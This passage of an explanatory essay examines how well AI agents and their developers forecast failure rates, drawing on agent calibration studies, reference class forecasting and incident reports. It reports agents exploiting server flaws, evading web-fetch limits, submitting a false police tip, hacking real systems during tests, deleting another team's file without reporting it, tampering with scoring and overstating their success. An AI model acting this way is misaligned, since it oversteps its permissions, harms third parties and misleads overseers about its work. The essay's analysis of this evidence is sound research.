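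All three models predicted at least twice as many successes as occurred. Before any work began, Gemini's estimated chance of success averaged 99%. The models also distinguished successes from failures slightly better before seeing a solution than after. This difference was in the same direction for all three models, but with only 100 tasks, it was not statistically significant for any of them. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair reassures the estimating agent, which then gives less weight to how hard the task was.

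A developer could try to correct an agent's estimates using its past results. If an agent that reports 73% confidence succeeds 35% of the time, the developer can lower its future estimates accordingly. This worked very well for GPT-5.2-Codex by one measure, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, which fell from 42 percentage points to 1.

Even after this correction, the agent's confidence adds almost nothing to a forecast of the overall failure rate. Because it hardly distinguishes good work from bad, nearly all of the corrected estimates must lie close to 35%. The developer already had that figure from the checked results needed to make the correction.

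Telling the estimating agent to look for bugs helped more in some cases. On one task, where a one-line fix had failed, a reviewer with ordinary instructions gave the fix an 85% chance of being correct. A reviewer told to find problems noticed that a later part of the program would still drop the missing field, and put the chance at 25%. Across all the models, the share of failed tasks that got an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the new instructions lowered the estimates for good and bad work about equally, so they didn't help it tell the two apart.

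Asking several models for a forecast adds little to asking one. Before the work began, the three models agreed 87% of the time on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. The estimates were too high whoever had written the code, so models favouring their own work can't fully explain the problem. GPT-5.2-Codex did rate its own repairs 23 points higher than those of other models, but Gemini rated GPT's repairs above its own.

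### Experience of failure

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models become more realistic after seeing themselves fail. They offered each model nine contracts in sequence, each to write a short program. The model earned a dollar if the program was correct and lost a dollar if it wasn't. Before each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. The instructions warned that some contracts were very hard and told the model to become more cautious if it had accepted a contract and failed.

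The researchers mixed tasks that every model had solved with tasks that every model had failed, so the true success rate was 50%. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would accept half the contracts and earn 50 cents per offer. All the models predicted success rates above 50%, and still did at the ninth contract.

Some of them nevertheless learned to act more carefully. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose. It had become less willing to risk acting on its own estimates, but no better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and roughly broke even. All the models made sensible decisions given their predictions, so their losses came from the predictions. Similarly, a firm with a sensible launch rule, such as "launch if we expect fewer than 5% failures",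 can still launch an unreliable agent if its estimate of the failure rate is too low.

Barkan and colleagues also asked models to estimate their chance of success after every step of 499 longer programming tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite with Claude Opus 4.5, whose average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% at three quarters. The two studies used different Claude models, tasks and instructions, any of which could explain the disagreement.

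The drop in Opus 4.5's estimates wasn't much use, because it was slightly larger on tasks the model went on to solve than on tasks it failed. Halfway through, the average estimate was 37%, 10 points above the true success rate. Three quarters of the way through, it was 10 points below.

The models in both studies are now old, and the tasks in the study by Kaddour and colleagues were hard for them. Hard tasks leave more room for overestimation, as Moore and Healy's account of overconfidence predicts. An agent that succeeds 97% of the time can't overestimate its success rate by more than 3 points, so subtracting GPT-5.2-Codex's 38-point gap from a refund agent's estimate of its own success rate would be a mistake. Barkan and colleagues found that more capable Claude models tended to be less overconfident on short tasks, but they found no such trend among GPT or Llama models.

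A developer can still use an agent's confidence estimates to decide which work to check first, if someone has measured how well they predict failure on similar tasks. With an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.64, checking the least confident runs would catch only a few more failures than checking the same number of runs at random.

### Failures outside the list of prohibitions

None of this evidence comes from a developer who launched an agent and was surprised, though incident reports come closer. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models did things they shouldn't have on real websites and servers. In some, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. It also submitted a sensitive form and used link-shortening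 services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world effect.

According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police form on 18 July. Its task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it told the police that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, but the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

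According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic explained that Claude was told never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The list roughly shows what the developers had imagined going wrong. They had thought of purchases and logins, and perhaps assumed that the ban on destructive submissions would cover the rest. People who forecast by picturing how a project will go tend to leave out obstacles similarly.

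It is harder to say what Anthropic had expected. Behaviour described as "unintended" may still have been expected, since a company that runs huge numbers of tests might privately assume that a few will go wrong like this. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. Philadelphia police complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report the tip. Anthropic seems to have become less confident after the incident that it would notice such failures, but its response doesn't show whether it also changed its estimate of how often they would happen.

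### Why incidents don't add up to a failure rate

The number of incidents that a company reports depends on four things:

$$\text{incidents reported} = n \times f \times d \times r,$$

where n is the number of runs, f is the failure rate, d is the share of failures that someone notices and r is the share of noticed failures that the company makes public. A list gives only the left-hand side. Suppose a shop reports ten wrongly paid refunds. If its agent handled 1,000 requests and staff found and reported every mistake, the failure rate is 1%. If it handled a million requests and staff found and reported one mistake in ten, the rate is 0.01%.

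Anthropic's search for more serious incidents shows that finding them depends heavily on the number of runs and on how carefully someone looks. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests of its hacking ability. An outside partner had built the tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet.

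Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and staff found the fourth incident in August while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

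*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes another case, with a much clearer count. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations.

Counting each of the break-ins as one transcript gives these rates:

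| What someone counted | Incidents | Runs or transcripts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins found by Anthropic's first search | 3 | about 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Break-ins found by its widest search | 4 | about 481 million | 1 in 120 million |
| Actions beyond the exercise in the AISI test | 9 | 43 | 1 in 5 |

None of these three results measures how often an agent would fail a customer, so a developer could learn almost nothing from them about the failure rate of a refund agent. The 481 million transcripts include many in which Claude probably had no chance to reach anyone else's computer, so the rate of 1 in 120 million is very weak evidence of what it does when it has that chance. The AISI test is at the other extreme, because AISI deliberately allowed internet access, the exercise called for hacking, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release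 models.

Comparing the lengths of incident lists is also misleading, because an agent can become safer every month and still produce more incidents as more people use it. A company that scans hundreds of millions of transcripts and publishes what it finds will also have a longer list than one that never looks. Most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed had no published internal safety results, so a short list will often mean only that a company has published little.

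Developers can use incident reports to decide what to test for. After the Philadelphia case, anyone whose agent browses the web can add a tip form to the test set and count how often the agent fills it in. A single confirmed incident also disproves a claim that such an incident can never happen.

When we know the number of runs, as in the AISI test, we can use the count to refute much weaker claims. Suppose someone had forecast that Mythos 5 would go beyond the exercise in 5% of runs. If the runs were independent, the chance of it happening nine or more times in 43 would have been about 1 in 4,000, so that forecast would almost certainly have been too optimistic. To learn whether Anthropic was too optimistic, we would need to know what rate it had expected under those conditions.

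## What is reference class forecasting, and does it improve forecasts?

Reference class forecasting is a procedure for making a forecast from the results of similar past cases. A developer who knows that forecasts tend to be too favourable can use it to work out what to forecast instead. Nearly all of its track record comes from forecasts of cost and time for roads, railways and buildings. The closest evidence about errors in a finished product comes from two small experiments with people who built spreadsheets.

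### From five steps to three

Kahneman and Tversky described the procedure in *Intuitive Prediction* as five steps. For the editor who has to predict a new book's sales, they would be:

1. Choose a reference class, such as first novels from the same publisher.
2. Find out how many copies the books in that class sold, including how often one did very badly or very well.
3. Estimate this book's sales from everything the editor knows about it.
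4. Judge how well such estimates predict sales.
5. Move the estimate towards the class average, and move it further if such estimates are poor guides.

The better an editor is at picking bestsellers, the less they should move their forecast for each book toward the class average, from all the way for an editor with no talent to hardly at all for one who is nearly always right.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes reference class forecasting in three steps: choose a class of similar past projects, establish the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project in that distribution. The class has to be broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough for its projects to be comparable to the new one.

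Another difference is that the editor collects outcomes (book sales), while Flyvbjerg's planner collects errors, meaning how far the final cost of each past project exceeded its estimate. The planner starts with the new project's own estimate and uses the past errors to decide how much to add. If today's planners estimate about as well as earlier ones did, nobody has to judge separately how good the new estimate is. To use this version, an AI developer would need to know both the failure rate each earlier team forecast and the rate that occurred, but companies rarely publish such forecasts.

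### Reading an uplift off the record

In 2004 Britain's Department for Transport published percentages, called uplifts, for planners to add to their cost estimates. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI had calculated them from finished projects. For each type of project, they ranked the inflation-adjusted cost overruns from smallest to largest. In 80% of the 172 road projects, the overrun was 32% or less, so a planner who adds 32% to the estimate for a new road should have about a 20% chance of exceeding the budget.

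| Risk of overrun that the planner accepts | Add for a road | Add for a railway |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 40% |
| 20% | 32% | 57% |
| 10% | 45% | 68% |

Flyvbjerg recommends the 50% row only for investors who will accept a high risk, or who fund many projects and can use savings on one to cover overruns on another. The lower rows suit a single project with no reserve.

His advice for investors with many projects sets the uplift slightly too low. The 15% uplift for roads is the median overrun, but the average was 20.4%, because a few roads went far over budget. An investor who added 15% to the budget of every road in a large portfolio would probably still go over budget overall. Similarly, a company planning staff for many agents needs the average failure rate, which may be worse than the rate for a typical launch.

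### Edinburgh's tram

The first recorded use of the uplifts came in October 2004, when the engineering firm Arup reviewed the plans for Edinburgh's Tram Line 2. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million, or 25%, for risk and optimism. Arup applied the railway uplifts to the base cost instead:

$$£255\text{m} \times 1.40 = £357\text{m}, \qquad £255\text{m} \times 1.57 \approx £400\text{m}.$$

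The promoter's total of about £320 million was therefore below even the budget with a 50% risk of overrun. Arup suspected that its own figures were also too low, because the uplifts came from projects that had reached the decision to build, and this one was at an earlier stage, when estimates are usually less reliable.

*Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018) describes how the planners of the wider tram network handled the warning. In 2005 they classed the tram as "standard" civil engineering, a category whose data came from three road projects. They cut that category's 44% uplift to 24% because they had made progress in managing 237 risks on their list.

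By the final business case of 2007, the planners had dropped the uplift for optimism. They relied instead on a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws thousands of combinations of possible problems, using the planners' own guesses about how likely and how costly each is. They concluded that a 15% allowance would be enough with 90% certainty, but in the railway data, that much certainty required an allowance of about 70%.

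Flyvbjerg and Budzier put the actual overrun at 52%. That matches a final cost of £776 million against the 2008 budget of £512 million, which already included £31 million for risk. Measured against the budget without that allowance, the overrun was about 61%, so a 57% uplift would have fallen slightly short. On either measure, the forecast based on railway data was much closer to the actual overrun than the simulation was.

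One tram project can't show whether the uplifts are accurate, since one project in five should exceed a budget with a 20% risk of overrun. Flyvbjerg was also assessing a method he had helped create. But the case shows how forecasters can avoid an unwelcome base rate. The planners had the railway data but chose a more favorable reference class, then argued that good management had removed the risk. A developer who compares a new agent only with the firm's two successful launches would also be choosing a favorable class.

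### Tests of accuracy

*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 papers on the method. In most of the comparisons it describes, the method did better than conventional forecasting. Cantarelli has published with Flyvbjerg, and another reviewer, Jeffrey Pinto, has published with Flyvbjerg's critics, so the review doesn't come from only one side of the debate.

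In the often-cited paper *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared the method with Monte Carlo simulation and with earned value management, which projects the final cost from the money spent and work completed so far. Reference class forecasting did best for both cost and time. However, according to Cantarelli and colleagues, the data came from a single construction project, so the result is little more than an illustration.

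Bayram and Al-Jibouri studied a much larger sample of 420 buildings in Turkey. Reference class forecasting improved on the conventional estimates, and early in a project it was the most accurate method they tried. Once the design was complete, statistical models did better. Past projects are most useful when planners know little about the new one, so an AI developer who has run an agent on a thousand realistic tasks should give the reference class less weight than one who has only a prototype.

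A study of Icelandic transport projects found no clear reason to adopt reference class forecasting, perhaps because the existing forecasts were already quite accurate, so there was little optimism for the method to correct.

In most of these tests, researchers took finished projects and calculated what the method would have predicted. Park (2021) objects in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* that such tests can't show how planners behave when their funding depends on the forecast. She compared British projects from before and after 2003, when the Treasury made the method mandatory for large projects. The average cost overrun fell from 38% to 5%. British projects also beat their target for staying within budget, while projects in the United States, which hadn't adopted the method, fell short of it.

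This is the best evidence that the method works in practice, but it has weaknesses. Park took the 38% from an earlier Treasury review of large public projects because the older records no longer existed, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Countries also differ in many ways besides their forecasting rules.

Higher budgets could explain the whole improvement without any project becoming cheaper. If a project costs £138 million and has a budget of £100 million, the overrun is 38%. With a budget of £131 million, it is 5%. A better forecast should reduce the overrun in this way. But managers may also spend the extra money simply because they have it, a danger that Park and Flyvbjerg both acknowledge. The overrun would then be low partly because spending rose to meet the budget. The same could happen with an agent if its developers are allowed to launch at a 12% failure rate and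 stop fixing faults when they reach it.

The Department for Transport later commissioned a revision, *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), which drew on many more projects:

| | Projects, 2004 | Projects, 2020 | Median overrun, 2004 | Median overrun, 2020 | Uplift for a 20% risk, 2004 | Uplift for a 20% risk, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
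| Rail | 46 | 355 | 40% | 19% | 57% | 60% |
| Roads | 172 | 977 | 15% | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 117 | 23% | 20% | 55% | 62% |

The median for railways halved in the larger sample, so a planner who had followed the old 50% row would have added about twice as much as the new data support. A road planner who had added 32%, expecting a 20% risk of overrun, faced a higher risk than that. The base rates themselves changed this much even though the original classes contained 46 railways and 172 roads, and many AI developers would probably find fewer than 20 comparable launches.

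The revision also covers 5,303 information technology projects. Their median cost overrun was zero, but the average was 42%, even after excluding the most extreme projects at either end. A fifth of them went more than 50% over budget. If agent launches follow a similar pattern, most forecasts will look fine and a few will be badly wrong, so a developer who asks only how the typical launch went will miss the main risk.

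Oxford Global Projects, the consultancy that wrote the revision, holds the database that grew out of Flyvbjerg's research, so it has an obvious interest in its conclusion that the method is still best practice. But it also published figures that undercut the earlier uplifts, and its claims are fairly modest. It says the method outperforms others only if the past projects are similar, large enough and numerous enough, and that combining it with a detailed estimate of the current project gives the best results.

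### What the critics dispute

Peter Love and colleagues disagree that optimism is the main cause of overruns. In Cantarelli and colleagues' summary, Love's group argues that big projects are complex and uncertain, and that forecasters make mistakes without being biased. They also argue that some estimators are too pessimistic, and that estimators in a group may correct one another. Love and colleagues add that researchers who assume bias from the start may be biased themselves.

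Flyvbjerg argued in 2006 that overruns were not ordinary mistakes. Ordinary mistakes would average about zero, and forecasts would have improved over 70 years as data and models got better, but neither was true.

I don't think average cost overruns settle whether planners are optimistic. Because costs can double but can't fall below zero, a planner who honestly forecasts the most likely cost will see overruns on average, even without optimism. Failure rates are skewed in the same way, since an agent forecast to fail 3% of the time can't do more than 3 points better but can easily do 20 points worse.

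The method can work whether past overruns came from optimism or from bad ground. If railways regularly cost 40% more than planned, adding 40% will improve the next forecast either way. The cause matters when someone wants to reduce the overruns. Pinto objects that correcting a total from past results ignores the reasons for those results. If poor ground surveys are to blame, better surveys would help more than a bigger budget. Similarly, a developer can learn from a base rate that refund agents fail more often than expected, but has to read the failed runs to find out that customers keep forgetting their order numbers.

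Themsen (2019), in *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, studied how officials drew up a budget with the method and makes a more radical criticism. He argues that nobody can estimate costs without some bias, so trying to remove it entirely is futile. The Edinburgh tram supports part of his argument, because its planners had to decide what kind of project a tram was and chose the answer that suited them. But a method can be useful without removing all bias, and Park's comparison, though flawed, is evidence that average errors can shrink even when judgement still enters the process.

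Deliberate exaggeration is harder to correct. Flyvbjerg thinks that reference class forecasting has little potential where forecasters profit from misleading people, unless someone penalises bad forecasts. Kahneman told Park that it could help even there, as long as independent agencies checked the forecasts. The two positions are similar in practice because both require an outsider with some power. Planners who know that an official will add 40% to their estimate can also lower it beforehand to compensate, and a vendor could do the same with an agent's forecast failure rate.

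### Telling builders how often others failed

A government can impose an uplift on a planner who still believes the original estimate. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2003) tested whether base rates change the builder's own mind, using university students who had taken two courses involving spreadsheets.

In Panko's first experiment, 80 students read a description of a company that sells slow cookers and built a spreadsheet to forecast its income over two years. Some worked alone and others in groups of three. Afterward, Panko asked each student to estimate the chance that the spreadsheet contained an error.

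| | Alone (35 students) | In threes (45 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated chance of an error | 18% | 13% |
| Median stated chance | 10% | 5% |
| Spreadsheets that had an error | 86% | 27% |

Every student who worked alone gave a figure below 86%. Panko later showed one class the results and asked who thought they were among the few who had got it right. Well over half of those who had worked alone raised their hands.

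This study directly compares builders' beliefs with their finished work, which is rarely done for AI agents. The groups were slightly more confident than the students who worked alone, and they look better calibrated only because they made fewer errors. There were only 15 groups, so the 27% represents four faulty spreadsheets.

Inexperience probably isn't the whole explanation. Panko cites an earlier study by Brown and Gould, in which nine highly experienced people built 27 spreadsheets. Errors turned up in 63% of the spreadsheets, though on average the builders had called themselves "quite confident".

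In his second experiment, Panko asked 55 students to complete a harder version of the income forecast and prepare a bid for building a wall. Before they started, he told about half of them that 80% of earlier students had made errors on the income task and 40% had made errors on the wall task.

| | Not told (27 students) | Told (28 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of an error, before building | 37% | 56% |
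| Stated chance of an error, after building | 31% | 43% |
| Spreadsheets that had an error | 69% | 57% |
| Students who got both spreadsheets right | 7% | 25% |

The first three rows average the two tasks. In Panko's table, 93% and 75% are the shares of students who got at least one task wrong. The table's label for them, "Both Incorrect", must be wrong, because only about half of the wall spreadsheets had errors.

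The students estimated the chance of an error in one spreadsheet, so their estimates should be compared with the share of spreadsheets that had at least one error. The warned students were almost exactly right before they began, estimating 56% when the actual share was 57%. The other students estimated 37%, and the actual share was 69%. Panko compared the estimates with the mislabelled row instead, and concluded that even the warned students were far too confident.

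The effect partly wore off. After building, the warned students' average had fallen to 43%, and on the wall task they were barely more cautious than the students who had not been warned. Panko suggests that people gain confidence as they catch and fix their own mistakes. An AI developer who has spent a month fixing bugs may gain confidence in the same way. It would be sensible to record a forecast soon after seeing the base rate, and to ask for evidence if the forecast later becomes more optimistic.

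The warned students also had better information than any developer is likely to get, because Panko gave them the error rate for the tasks they were about to do. Some may simply have repeated a number close to the one they had just read.

Their work may have improved too, but the evidence for that is weak. The 7% was two students out of 27, and the 25% was seven out of 28. Panko used a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. The result would not have been significant at the usual threshold in a standard two-sided test.

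Panko also asked the students how likely an error was in any one cell, and their average answer was 12.5%. With 42 cells in the income task, that would make at least one error almost certain (99.6%), yet they thought they had a fair chance of producing a spreadsheet without errors. In other experiments with similar tasks, builders had made errors in only about 1% to 6% of cells. So the students overestimated the chance of an error in each cell but underestimated the chance that the spreadsheet would contain one, which is the mistake people make with long series of marble draws.

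### Learning from one's own misses

Builders might forecast better if they repeatedly saw their own results. In *Assessing Uncertainty of Software Development Effort Estimates*, Gruschke and Jørgensen gave programmers an unusually good opportunity to learn this way. Before each task, a programmer estimated how long it would take and stated the chance that the actual time would fall within certain ranges around the estimate. The programmer then did the work and could immediately compare the actual time with the estimate.

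Five students each completed 14 to 18 small, unrelated tasks, and ten professionals completed five larger changes to one website.

| | Within 10% of the estimate: stated chance | Actual share | Between 60% and 150% of the estimate: stated chance | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first five tasks | 50% | 16% | 82% | 68% |
| Students, last five tasks | 43% | 8% | 80% | 64% |
| Professionals, first three tasks | 56% | 7% | 80% | 50% |
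| Professionals, last two tasks | 62% | 35% | 81% | 70% |

As a group, the students learned nothing about their own uncertainty. The professionals seemed to improve because their estimates became more accurate as they got to know the website, which put more results inside their ranges. Their confidence hardly changed. Before the last task, one professional was still 95% sure that the result would fall within the widest range, from half his estimate to double it, although nearly every earlier result had fallen outside it.

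Four of the five students had typical errors close to zero, and the fifth usually allowed too much time. Their estimates were overprecise but not generally too low, so an uplift would not have helped them.

The programmers also explained away their misses. They usually counted a task that ran five minutes outside a range as a hit, and they often dismissed very large overruns as exceptions. Three students who explicitly compared their confidence with earlier results improved somewhat, and the two who went by feel improved less, but a sample of five is only weak evidence. Most of the professionals also referred to earlier tasks at some point, but only one clearly adjusted his confidence.

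Setting time aside to reflect on past estimates doesn't seem to improve later ones. In *The Impact of Lessons-Learned Sessions on Effort Estimation and Uncertainty Assessments*, Jørgensen and Gruschke studied 20 professionals, half of whom spent at least 30 minutes after each task analysing how their estimates had gone. That half's estimates and ranges were no better than the other half's.

Feedback works in some settings. Panko cites research in which people became less overconfident over a long series of questions when they learned the answer to each one. Expert bridge players, who analyse the result of every hand, judge their chances well, while blackjack dealers, who have no reason to study the results, do no better than anyone else. An AI developer gets thousands of results from individual runs but may make only one or two launch forecasts a year, so they could become very good at predicting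 whether the next refund will succeed while getting almost no practice at predicting a failure rate after launch.

A company can calculate the range from past errors instead of relying on people's ability to learn. Jørgensen and Sjøberg proposed this for software projects in *An Effort Prediction Interval Approach*. For example, if nine out of ten similar projects had taken between 80% and 220% of their estimated time, the planner would put the same range around the new estimate. Gruschke and Jørgensen warn that such ranges can be too wide to be useful when there are few past projects, and that professionals use the available information more efficiently, although they are overconfident.

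Short training has better evidence behind it, though from a different kind of forecasting. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) studied volunteers who predicted world events in a four-year tournament. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to training that took less than an hour and included looking for comparison classes. Each year, the trained forecasters' error scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained forecasters. The training also taught other techniques, so comparison classes may account for only part of the improvement. The volunteers also weren't predicting how well their own work would perform. A developer who has spent months building an agent might complete the same training and still decide that the comparison class doesn't apply to this launch.

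In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed and writes down why. The published studies mostly measure how many problems people think of and how confident they feel afterwards, so they don't show that forecasts become more accurate. The list is still useful for choosing what to test.

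## Which past cases should a new agent be compared with?

Before using a base rate, a developer has to choose a reference class, and that choice can change the forecast greatly. Suppose a firm has built an agent that reads suppliers' invoices, matches each to a purchase order and schedules the payment. A run succeeds if the right supplier gets the right amount on the right date. The firm has already launched six agents for other jobs and an earlier version of this one. Other firms run invoice agents too, and researchers have tested many agents on public benchmarks. The new agent could be compared with any of these, but they failed at different rates.

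Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In 1876 the logician John Venn asked how likely it was that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption, would live to sixty-one. The answer depends on whether Smith is compared with other fifty-year-olds, other Englishmen or other consumptives, because each group has its own death rate. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that the problem arises for versions of several theories of probability, including some that treat a probability as a person's degree of belief. Many philosophers had thought it was fatal only to the theory that probabilities are frequencies. If Hájek is right, a developer who calls a 5% forecast a personal judgement still faces the problem, because explaining why it is 5% and not 15% will probably mean appealing to some set of earlier cases.

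Hans Reichenbach, who named the problem, advised people to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics, but several classes often fit that description. For example, agents that did the same work on an older model and agents that did other work on the same model may be equally narrow classes with very different failure rates. The philosopher James Franklin has suggested matching the new case on every feature that is correlated with the outcome. For AI agents, there is some evidence about which features those are.

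### What has to match

How often an agent succeeds depends heavily on the task. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, studied records of agents that had attempted the same tasks repeatedly. In one example, an agent solved one programming task nine times out of ten and another, from the same software project, one time in ten. They also cite a study in which Ge and others predicted which programming tasks agents would solve, using only information available before the agent started. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.84 on new tasks, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0.79 when based on the written task description alone. The agents that Kaddour and colleagues asked to judge finished work did much worse, though on different tasks.

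"Agents that repair software" is too broad a class for a single failure rate to be useful. In the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used, agents built on three Llama 3 models failed in 83% of runs on one set of programming tasks, while an agent built on a newer Qwen model failed in 52% of runs on another set.

The underlying model matters too. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security firm launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent shouldn't cross. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan tested 20 models on the same 25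 scenarios. These are five of them:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. Rates vary widely even among Google's models, and the two Gemini 4 models, which Gray Swan lists six days apart, differ by a factor of more than two. An average over all 20 models would be a poor forecast for an agent built on almost any of them. These rates cover only forbidden shortcuts, so they aren't overall failure rates for an invoice agent, which can also misread a total. But if a firm has changed its agent's model since the last launch, the old record may be a bad guide to how often the new agent will take a forbidden shortcut.

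Cheating also depends on the setting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labelled as rejected. So an invoice agent that can read other agents' work logs belongs in a different class from one that works alone, even if the model and the invoices are the same.

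Two reports about cheating can seem to contradict each other when they count different things. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks. This counts models, so even a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs would probably be included if someone ran it often enough. A developer who needs a failure rate has to find out how many runs involved cheating, out of how many in total.

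### Four classes for the invoice agent

The firm can now compare its options. The figures here are invented:

| Class | Failure rate | Similarity to the new agent | Number of cases | Age | Who counted the failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's six other agents | 3% to 19% | Same builders, other work | 6 launches | Up to 3 years | The team |
| The previous version | 7% | Same work, older model | 1 launch, with 2,000 checked invoices | 8 months | The firm's accountants |
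| Other firms' invoice agents | 1% to 2% | Same work, other suppliers | 3 launches | Unknown | The vendors that sold them |
| Public benchmarks | 20% to 60% | Similar tools, invented tasks | Dozens of models, no launches | Days to years | Independent researchers |

The previous version is the natural place to start. It handled the same suppliers' invoices in the same payments system, and the accountants checked 2,000 of them, enough to estimate its failure rate to within about one percentage point. OpenAI likewise used the previous model's rate as the baseline when it tested its forecasts of a new model's behaviour. But the invoices all come from one launch, so they can't be used to estimate how much failure rates vary between launches. If the new version will also handle invoices in foreign currencies, which the old one passed to staff, the 7% failure rate leaves out the part of the job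 most likely to go wrong.

The six other agents provide some of the missing variation. The same people built them, probably with the same testing habits and the same rush before launch, but the agents did different work, and six is a small number. Even if the new launch is comparable to those six, it has a one in seven chance of turning out worse than all of them, so 19% is not a safe upper limit.

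Vendors' figures for other firms' invoice agents may be misleading, because vendors choose which customers to write about and are unlikely to choose one whose agent paid the wrong supplier. Staufer and colleagues' index of 30 prominent agents shows how little companies publish even about their main products. Public collections of failures don't fill the gap. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has gathered 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, and METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, but neither gives the number of runs that went well, so a developer can't calculate a failure rate from them.

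Better records of real use are possible. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. This rate comes from work that people wanted done, but it would be far too low as an overall failure rate because it covers only severe cases of one kind of fault, in coding. If accountants kept similar records of invoice agents and shared them, other firms' launches could easily become the best class of the four.

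On public benchmarks, researchers count every run, including the failures, and often test a new model within days. But no real customers are involved, and the tasks may be much harder than processing ordinary invoices. The scores can also be too high. NIST, the American government's standards institute, describes agents that solved test tasks by finding information they weren't supposed to have. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports such leaks in its own set-up for GAIA, a test of general assistants. The agent could open a file containing the correct answer, some folder names revealed which benchmark it was, and copies of the answers were on public websites. The Princeton researchers fixed these leaks, but a developer who looks up a benchmark score usually can't tell whether its testers did the same.

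A firm with a single launch to forecast has to choose among these classes by judgement. One that launches hundreds of agents can check which class would have given the best forecasts for its earlier launches, and use that one. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues more generally that when someone makes many predictions at once, statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem, though they can't solve it for an individual case. A large vendor or an insurer can therefore choose a class much more reliably than a firm that builds one agent a year.

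### Failed projects are not failed runs

Some readers will treat the claim that 95% of AI projects fail as a base rate for AI. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from MIT's NANDA project. It became famous through headlines such as one in Fortune saying that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing (Estrada, 2025, *MIT report*).

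The 95% includes many organisations that never ran a pilot. For AI tools built for a particular task, Challapally and colleagues give these figures, which are shares of all organisations:

| Stage | Task-specific tools | General chatbots such as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 60% | 80% |
| Piloted | 20% | 50% |
| Successfully implemented | 5% | 40% |

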